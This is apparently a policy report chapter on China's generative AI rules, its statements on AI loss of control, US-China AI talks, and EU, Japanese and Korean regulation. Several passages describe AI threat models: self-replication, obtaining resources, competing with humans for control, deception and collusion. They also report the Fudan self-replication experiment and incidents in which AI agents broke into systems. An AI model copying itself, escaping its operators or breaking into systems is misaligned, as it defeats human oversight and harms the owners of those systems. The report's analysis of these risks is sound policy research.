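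The 90 percent mark applies to all the answers together, so a chatbot could fail every question on one risk and still pass. If the company wrote only the minimum 50 questions on age discrimination, a chatbot that failed all of them could still score about 97.5 percent on the full 2,000. It could not pass if it failed every question in the first group, because those eight risks have at least 400 questions, a fifth of the total.

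A larger weakness is that the company writes the test questions, so it knows them in advance and can score well by making them easy. Regulators and outside evaluators can use the same methods to check its work, but the CSET translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

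After finishing the assessment, the company files through the local branch of the CAC. In February 2026, officials in Beijing said they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If the company built its chatbot on somebody else's filed model, it only has to register the product locally.

After the launch, the company must display the model's name and filing number. It must update its list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords weekly and its test questions monthly, and reassess the chatbot after any important upgrade. Users must be able to stop the company from training on their conversations, and if the option is in a menu, it should take no more than four clicks to reach.

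### 1,245 services

Despite the name, "filing" works much like a licence, because a company that skips it risks losing its product. From April 2026 the CAC ran a campaign against AI services that broke the rules, including those that had failed to file. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports the CAC's July announcement that officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and had removed over six million pieces of illegal information. Huawei added a check of filings and labels to its app store. The figures are the regulator's own and don't separate serious violations from missing paperwork, but they show that officials enforce the rules.

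By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing and 955 products built on them had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The national list therefore grew by about 50 services a month in 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025. Having to file has evidently not stopped companies from launching products, though the number that gave up is unknown.

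ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these totals count registered services, not models or companies. One company may file several services, and models that stay in the laboratory aren't counted. The totals include services from foreign companies. Apple and Samsung were among seven companies that completed filings in July for AI that runs directly on phones.

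### Visible and hidden labels

The generative AI measures required providers to label images and video using the method in the deep synthesis rules. In March 2025, the CAC and three other departments issued much more detailed labelling measures, which require two kinds of label.

People can see or hear the first kind of label, such as a line of text beside a chatbot's answer, a mark on a picture, a notice at the start of a video, or a spoken warning in a recording. The second kind is in the file's metadata, which software reads but people usually don't see. It records that AI generated the content, which provider's service made it, and a reference number.

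The company whose AI made the content has to add the labels. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the user then becomes responsible for labeling it, and the company must keep a record for at least six months. People who post AI-generated content online must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

The platform that carries the content does the checking, with three possible results:

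- If the metadata identifies the file as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers so.
- If the metadata is silent but the user has declared the content, the platform describes it as possibly AI-generated.
- If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform finds other signs of AI, it describes the content as suspected.

App stores must ask whether an app generates content with AI and check its labelling documents.

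The three results are a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because metadata is easily lost. Someone who photographs a screen creates a new file without the original metadata, and someone who wants to deceive others can use a model that adds no label. Labels will therefore work best on honest users and large companies. Platforms have to detect everyone else's AI content themselves, and detection software makes mistakes. Problems continued in February 2026, when regulators acted against false information that carried no AI label, according to Merits & Tree.

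### AI companions

The newest rules address how chatbots affect their users over time. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other departments in April 2026. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools unless these also provide such interaction.

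Latham & Watkins describe the main duties article by article:

- **Dependence.** Providers may not design a service to replace real relationships or to cause addiction, and may not flatter users excessively. They must tell people that they are talking to AI. When a user shows signs of dependence, they must repeat this and display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.
- **Minors.** Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or virtual family member. For children under 14, other human-like services require a guardian's consent. Providers must try to identify minors and move them to a restricted version with parental controls.
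- **Crises.** If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must respond calmly and encourage the person to seek help. If it detects a risk to life, such as talk of suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- **Exit.** When a user asks to leave, the service must stop at once and may not keep the conversation going. A provider that closes a service must warn its users in advance where possible.

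The duty to act in a crisis could save lives, but it also requires a company to monitor some of the most private conversations people have, because detecting a suicidal message means processing the messages around it. The company needs separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information, and users can delete their chat history.

Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for a large company, but an order to stop taking new users or close the service would cost far more.

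The big companies removed humanlike personas from their chatbots without waiting for an order. Tencent's Yuanbao did so in June, and Alibaba's Qwen began on 10 July, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. ByteDance's Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users, followed on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. The personas had included virtual girlfriends and boyfriends, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop idols. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* adds that Doubao directed its users to a separate companion app.

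That detail suggests ByteDance was limiting where the new duties applied more than leaving the business. Because the rules exclude ordinary assistants, a company that moves its companions elsewhere can run its main chatbot without age checks or emergency contacts. The CAC's notice for September and October lists one human-like service among the 133 new filings, so few companies seem to have rushed into this market under the new rules.

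### The general law that has not arrived

The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Its 2025 plan dropped the draft and mentioned only legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. According to Merits & Tree, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said on 31 July 2026 that the government would speed up work on the law.

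Officials have not fully explained the delay. One plausible reason is that ministries can revise their own rules quickly, while a national law would fix definitions and liability in a field that changes every few months. Economic policy is another plausible reason. The day before the spokesperson's announcement, the party leadership had called for wider use of AI across the economy as well as better governance of it. Local governments were already competing for AI companies. Xiamen and Hangzhou published draft regulations to promote the industry, and Wuhan proposed to subsidise what companies spend on running AI agents.

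China's legislature added AI to an existing statute, the Cybersecurity Law. The amended law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article in which the state promises to support AI research, training data and computing power, improve ethical standards, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article gives regulators a firmer legal basis for future rules, but it places no new duty on companies that train or sell models. The amended penalties may matter more, because the 2023 measures rely on this law for penalties, and it now allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about 1.5 million dollars) for the most serious violations.

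### Political control or consumer protection?

Some observers see these rules mainly as an extension of censorship. ABC Color places them within Beijing's system for controlling information on the internet, and their design supports this view. The CAC requires an assessment and filing when a service can influence public opinion, whereas a regulator concerned only with consumers would probably begin with services that can hurt their users, such as medical or financial advice. The national standard sets a minimum of 200 forbidden keywords for each risk in the socialist-values group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but sets no minimum for commercial violations or violations of personal rights. The ban on harming the nation's image and the duty of companies to report their users also have no obvious benefit for consumers.

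But censorship doesn't explain why the rules limit unfair prices, require a button that turns off recommendations, or require a reminder after two hours with a virtual friend. Governments elsewhere worry about the same things. Since January 2026, California has required AI companions to block conversations about suicide, and American families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged dangerous dependence. Merits & Tree sees the companion rules as part of a shift from technical security towards product responsibility and users' rights. The firm states this product view directly when it writes that a provider cannot reduce its liability by blaming the machine's "autonomous behaviour".

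Both readings are partly right, because the rules protect consumers and also censor opinions. The newer rules devote more space to consumer protection than the older ones do. Both purposes rely on the same legal device, which makes a provider responsible for everything its chatbot produces, whether that is a dangerous diet or a forbidden opinion. Trump's order against "woke AI" used a weaker form of this device for the models that federal agencies buy, while China applies it to all AI that the public can use.

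The two aims sometimes conflict, and political control then takes priority. A consumer who asks a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989 wants an accurate answer, but Chinese chatbots are well known for declining to give one. The national standard requires providers to improve accuracy, but it defines accuracy partly as agreement with "mainstream perception", which the Chinese authorities heavily influence.

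## Does China also plan for loss of control?

Chinese leaders and regulators have written about losing control of AI since 2023, but in texts that place no obligations on companies. None of the duties that China does place on chatbot companies deals with a model that escapes its operators. Observers often conclude that Beijing cares about little besides content, which is a fair description of the binding rules but leaves out these other texts.

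### Warnings to the world and to officials

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The initiative asked developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk. It also called for keeping the technology away from terrorists and organised criminals.

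The initiative also served foreign policy goals. In it, the government objected to "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, plainly a reference to the US controls on advanced chips introduced a year earlier. A country that wants restricted chips has an interest in looking responsible, so the initiative alone is weak evidence that Chinese leaders were worried.

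Party documents are better evidence, because they instruct Chinese officials. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a sixty-article decision on reform, in which it told the government to establish a system for supervising AI safety. That clause appears in an article on public safety, which also covers disaster relief, food and medicines, and biosecurity. Generative AI is in a different article, on managing the internet and public opinion, so the Party evidently saw content and safety as separate jobs. But the clause doesn't specify what the supervisors should look for, and its word for safety, *ānquán*, can also mean security.

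In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's two dozen most senior leaders, that AI posed unprecedented risks. He asked for laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Censors could already find and remove forbidden posts, which suggests that he had faster or less familiar dangers in mind. But he didn't name them, and he spoke at length about making China self-reliant in chips and software.

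### A framework that describes the danger

Chinese officials have been most explicit about loss of control in a technical document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The framework warns that AI might one day obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. It lists this under ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order.

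Version 2.0 came out in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the agency behind the content rules. It added "preventing loss of control" to its guiding principles. It did not rule out a sudden leap in AI's abilities, after which a system might "compete with humans for control", and it advised keeping a way to cut a system off in an emergency. The document takes the agent view of AI, although the agency's binding rules take the product view.

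On catastrophic misuse, the drafters feared that extremists could use AI models to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and that existing controls on such knowledge would stop working. They called this a "loss of control" as well, using the same Chinese word, *shīkòng*, for the state losing control of dangerous knowledge and for humans losing control of an AI system. Counting how often the word appears in Chinese texts would therefore exaggerate how much attention rogue AI receives in them.

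The framework contains no penalties, and a company could ignore its advice on loss of control without breaking the law. It could still matter later, because the national standard for chatbots also began as guidance from the same committee.

### An association without a laboratory

In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris, around the time of the AI Action Summit. The members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. They present the association abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

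The association is a network of existing organisations rather than a government institute with its own testers. It can send experts to international meetings, and its members run tests in their own laboratories. Companies give the British institute unreleased models, but there is no sign that they give the association any. The association's English name puts safety before development, an order its Chinese name reverses.

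Chinese researchers have nonetheless tested for some of the dangers in the framework. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University published *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. The researchers told two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate running copy in half the trials and Alibaba's in 90 percent. The title overstates the result, because the researchers supplied the goal and the software tools, and the models did not have to break into another computer or steal their own weights. The experiment showed that two fairly small models could copy themselves, which is one step in an escape.

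The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory ran a broader set of tests with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Their July 2025 report covered cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, self-replication, AI research without human control, and collusion between AI systems. For each danger they set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. No tested model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out the same for biology and chemistry.

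Much less is public about what companies do. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments on safety teams and testing. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing an unnamed source, reported that DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks such as self-replication, but DeepSeek had not published the results. The Future of Life Institute graded AI companies on safety that summer and gave DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Zhipu, an F. Like Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments, these grades depend heavily on what companies disclose.

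### Development still comes first

The State Council's "AI Plus" programme, from August 2025, aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and public services. It sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Its passage on safety mentions opaque algorithms, false answers and discrimination.

The target for agents is hard to reconcile with the fear of losing control, since wide deployment gives a badly aligned system more opportunity to do harm. Chinese officials may think that today's agents are too weak to be dangerous, as Bengio and colleagues concluded about the systems of 2025. If so, they need a way to notice when agents become capable enough to be dangerous, and Xi's monitoring and warning system would be the obvious choice.

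Abroad, China has mostly offered other countries access to AI. Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's advisers published their own plan. Most of its thirteen points concern computing power, data, open technology, standards and help for poorer countries. One covers safety, with proposals to assess risks, build testing systems and share information about threats. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies.

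That appeals to governments with little computing power. It would also give China a leading role in writing the rules, whereas at Bletchley it was a guest, and Sunak had to defend inviting it.

### The talks with Washington

American and Chinese officials first held government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and each side complained about the other. Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government was known to be planning to give up that control, so they conceded little by agreeing. The agreement was still more specific than most later texts because it named a particular decision.

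The subject returned to the leaders' meetings in 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, and according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two meetings together produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. Shortly before the Washington summit, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent led talks on AI in New York as part of a round of trade negotiations. Wallstreetcn reported on 24 September that China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI, though it was the first only within the trade negotiations. Putting AI under the trade negotiators gave it senior attention, but also meant it was discussed alongside tariffs and farm exports.

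| Meeting | What the Americans reported | What the Chinese reported |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | They raised misuse of AI, including by China | They protested against American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | A "China-US AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
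| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved | AI must always remain under human control |

In Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold a continuing dialogue. The Americans called the talks a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry kept "artificial intelligence" in its own account (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*), and Xi was still using the term in November. A few days after the summit, Trump ordered US agencies to change their vocabulary, but there is little sign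 that China changed its own.

The disagreement over the name is harmless as long as both sides mean the same systems, but a disagreement over what counts as an "incident" would matter much more. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the word would cover a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer the call.

The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI took a week to trace to its own agents, shows why a channel might help. If an American company's agents had entered a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing would have had to decide during that week whether the United States was attacking them. Washington could have called to explain, but only if it knew what had happened.

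For that reason Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. He expected unauthorised access by an AI agent to be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would lead to fewer notifications, but it would exclude a break-in that hurt nobody and could still look like espionage.

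### The meeting due in November

Chinese officials wanted the next round of talks to settle some of these questions. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described an agenda after talking to people close to the negotiations (Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The two sides would define a major risk and decide which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would also settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Bessent instead expected to share good practice in "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and in keeping human judgement in command.

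Both lists deal with frontier risk, and neither mentions forbidden content. China's list is also useful to Beijing because a duty to report would at first bring admissions mainly from American companies, which disclosed the summer's break-ins.

It is unclear whether the officials met. When a reporter asked for a date on 8 October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's news ticker. Bessent promised the exchange again in the week before Trump's trip to Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News then reported that both sides had formally confirmed the meeting for 27 November. Three days before that date, an editor's caption beside Gilad Abiri's column in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still listed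 the meeting only as due in November. United Daily News is the only source for the exact date, and neither government is known to have announced a result.

Trump and Xi themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His words were almost the same as those of the 2023 initiative. On the same day, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two positions in its headline. That contrast is somewhat overstated, because Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for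 safety, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and he had never ruled out talking to China about particular dangers.

The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers far more than nuclear weapons but is vaguer, since "involved" could describe a commander who approves a whole campaign or one who confirms each strike. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. The Chinese account contains no limit on military systems.

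A dispute over chips also threatened the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The head of Nvidia had just resigned over his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, amid scrutiny of chips that had allegedly reached China illegally. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the scandal had probably made talks on AI safety less likely, because Chinese officials saw an internal fight in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to.

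### Diplomacy or preparation?

One argument for treating China's safety language as diplomacy is that the warnings appear in an international initiative, a framework without legal force and remarks to an American president, while the binding rules cover only content, consumers and data. The association that represents Chinese AI safety also made its debut abroad, in Paris. Chinese diplomats tend to raise safety alongside their objection to American export controls, which helps them present those controls as an obstacle to cooperation against a shared danger. On this view, China gives up nothing by using this language, since its companies can still train whatever they like.

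The Party's decision and Xi's speech to the Politburo were meant mainly for a domestic audience, so diplomacy doesn't explain them. Nor does it explain why a standards committee would describe dangers in a document for engineers and companies. Chinese regulators often begin with guidance and make it binding once they have seen it work, as they did with the chatbot tests. The amended Cybersecurity Law already calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks. If this reading is right, binding duties should follow in a few years.

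Both explanations can be true, because a government can worry about a danger and also use that worry in negotiations. The texts for officials make it hard to believe the concern is only for show. But the concern doesn't show that China has a plan. The Party has been asking for a system to supervise AI safety since July 2024 and has not published one that covers loss of control.

Better evidence would have to come from rules and tests. The clearest sign of preparation would be a requirement that Chinese companies report serious incidents during training and internal testing, which the current rules on public services do not cover. By Triolo's argument, this requirement would also be a good test of the talks, because China cannot promise to warn Washington about incidents that its own companies need not report to it. Another sign would be a standard that requires developers to test for self-replication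 and deception before release and lets officials delay a model that fails. Abiri, in Caixin, wanted the two governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before they release a system.

The draft AI law, which a government spokesperson promised in July to speed up, will provide evidence either way. If it exempts research and covers only services for the public, the diplomatic reading of China's statements on loss of control will look stronger. A safety duty that starts with training would be hard to explain as diplomacy, because it would slow Chinese laboratories in a race their government badly wants them to win.

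## Did the EU, Japan, South Korea and the UN follow?

The American and British governments changed their language within weeks of each other in early 2025, but the dates don't quite fit the idea that their allies then followed them. European leaders were already worrying about the cost of regulation before Trump won the 2024 election, and South Korea's parliament passed a law with safety duties for frontier models less than a month before he took office.

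### Europe turns to competitiveness

In her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the experts' one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. A year later, the emphasis was very different in a report on European competitiveness that she had requested from Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Draghi traced much of the continent's slow growth to its weakness in digital technology, and argued that overlapping rules, including those on data and AI, made it harder for young firms to grow.

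At the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen promoted 200 billion euros of investment, including 20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train the biggest models. In the same week, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive because it expected no agreement on it. The proposal would have helped people who sued over harm from AI by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's harmful output.

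The EU kept a separate 2024 directive that extends liability for defective products to software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Liability is the main remedy when AI is treated as an ordinary product, so the EU seems to have retreated from that view only partly, if at all.

The Commission went further on 19 November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The Omnibus amends the AI Act, the EU's general AI law of 2024, which puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Its aims, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), are to simplify the law, reduce the regulatory burden and deal with "acknowledged implementation challenges".

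The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply. Companies now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, sixteen months longer than before, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The same law also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The National Law Review therefore warned readers not to treat the Omnibus as a "broad pause" on regulation. The law also gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

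That is fair, but sixteen months is a long time for the people the high-risk rules were meant to protect. If a credit-scoring system wrongly rejects someone in early 2027, that person can still use older data protection and discrimination laws, but the AI Act's requirements for the system won't apply until December.

### Europe keeps its rules for the largest models

The EU did not postpone the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order. Meta says it used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which is above the EU threshold but well below the American one.

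Developers of such models have had to assess and reduce these risks since 2 August 2025. The Act leaves the details open, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice, with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The code is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that refuse must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

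The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3 as an example in a statement on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu. Companies must look at four risks by default:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people;
- loss of control.

A company first writes a framework describing how it will identify and limit these risks. It then assesses each model, adds safeguards, reports the results and keeps monitoring the model after release. It must also let external evaluators examine the model, which was one of the more controversial provisions. Researchers at CSET called the chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

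Loss of control thus has a firmer place in European rules than it ever had in American or British ones. In a press release quoted by ASIS International, Commission officials named "risks related to loss of control over the model" alongside chemical and biological weapons. Yet the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the text with the most detailed duties on frontier risk, opens in terms of growth, giving its overarching objective as improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI.

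On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties for newer models, and it gains the same power over older ones a year later. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model and, in serious cases, take it off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Neither the American officials who review frontier models under Trump's June order nor the British institute can do any of this. The Omnibus came into force the week before these powers took effect and left them in place. According to Orrick, it also expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

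These rules have a gap similar to the one in China's. The duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, so they largely do not cover a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it for its own staff. The AI Act would have been of limited use against a break-in by an unreleased model during a test in California.

Before Bletchley, critics feared that focusing on frontier risk would draw attention away from the harms AI was already causing. The EU's timetable gives that fear some support. By the end of 2026 the Commission can fine a company for neglecting the risk of losing control of its newest model, but nobody can yet enforce the AI Act's main rules on software that sorts job applications. This is partly because a few developers are easier to supervise than thousands of employers and lenders. Even so, the turn to competitiveness mostly affected rules on everyday uses.

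### Japan wants to be friendly to AI

As chair of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, Japan led the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. The G7 leaders published the process's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Japanese government was signalling in early 2024 that it preferred strong regulation at home.

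Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI on 28 May 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* gives two reasons for the law: Japan was "lagging behind in AI development and use", and many citizens were concerned about AI. Officials wanted Japan to become the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI.

The stated aim of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025) is to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy. Its principles include keeping the ability to do AI research in Japan and making Japanese industry more competitive. One paragraph covers risk, mentioning crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Under the act, companies should try to become more efficient through "active utilization"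 of AI and must cooperate with the government's measures. Citizens should try to take more interest in AI.

The government's main power over companies comes from Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act, which lets it study cases where misuse of AI has infringed people's rights and then give guidance and advice. The law has no penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* calls this approach "innovation-first", and few statutes would fit the innovation frame better. In December 2025 the cabinet followed the law with the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which repeats the aim of becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

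The cabinet replaced that plan after less than seven months. It approved a second one on 14 July 2026, after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos. Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* reports that the new plan calls for stronger cyber defences, a much more capable Japanese AI safety institute and less dependence on any one country or company. The government still wanted growth, and the slogan in the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) is "A Stronger Nation. Greater Prosperity."

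### Japan considers penalties

In October 2026 Japan's government appointed seven people, mostly academics and lawyers, to reconsider its 2025 AI law. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), officials set up the group because of growing concern that a powerful model could put lives in serious danger, either because people misused it or because it behaved in unexpected ways. The concern about unexpected behavior belongs to the agent view, which is absent from the 2025 law.

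The officials who support the group divided AI systems into powerful ones and the rest, and risks into certain specified ones and the rest. They proposed new binding law only where a powerful system meets a specified risk, and left everything else to existing laws and guidelines. Within that area:

- companies would have to take safety measures;
- they would have to report information on risks to the government;
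- officials could recommend that a company do more;
- if necessary, officials could issue orders, with penalties for disobeying them.

Nobody has settled which systems count as powerful. The officials compared the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations with the 10²⁶ used in California. One member of the group expected that less computing would be needed to reach a given capability, and thought the law should also take into account what a model can do. Others worried about foreign developers and about companies that cannot tell whether the rules apply to them. If Japan cannot enforce its rules abroad, the burden will fall mainly on Japanese firms, which are not building the most capable models.

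On 27 November the Japanese government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill. According to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a report from Jiji Press, it would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. That duty is narrower than the group's original concern. It fits the security frame, much like Trump's June order, but is tougher because it carries penalties. The government still has to write the bill and get it through parliament, which gives companies time to lobby against it.

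Japan's government had tried loose regulation for little more than a year when Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the group's first meeting that the debate had moved beyond the simple question of whether to tighten or loosen regulation.

### South Korea promotes and regulates at once

South Korean lawmakers began with a bill to promote the industry. In February 2023 a parliamentary subcommittee approved a version based on the principle of allowing new AI first and regulating it afterwards. The final law, the AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its purpose clause, which CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026) quotes in part, starts with human rights and dignity, and the law is also meant to make the country more competitive. *South Korea AI Basic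 Act*, from the US International Trade Administration, describes the law as combining industrial promotion with "baseline obligations" on safety and transparency.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law's obligations into three groups. Providers of generative AI must disclose its use, companies that use AI in sensitive fields have wider duties, and developers of frontier models have safety duties.

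Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. This is in effect the threshold from Biden's order, which Trump had revoked a year before the South Korean law took effect. Operators of these systems may have to plan for risks and protect users throughout the life of the system. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* records that, on the day the law took effect, the science ministry issued guidelines on identifying and reducing foreseeable risks and on continuous monitoring.

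*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials presented these duties as a world first. South Korea may have been the first single country to impose such duties, but the EU's duties for frontier developers had already applied for more than five months, and their threshold was ten times lower.

South Korea is much less strict about punishment. During the public consultation, some people asked the Ministry of Science and ICT to suspend the obligations altogether. The ministry refused but promised flexible enforcement, according to Yoo (2025) in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. In a release on the draft decree, the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

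The duty has some value even with a small fine. A large company has reasons to obey a published law in a country where it wants to sell to banks and government offices, and officials can raise the fine later more easily than they could create a new duty. But although South Korean lawmakers accepted that frontier models are dangerous enough to need their own rules, the ministry enforced those rules as if its main worry were discouraging investment.

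### The UN adds loss of control to development

UN member states have mostly discussed AI as a question of who benefits from it. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed in March 2024 and members adopted without a vote, was about using safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies:

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from different regions, who summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without recommending policies.
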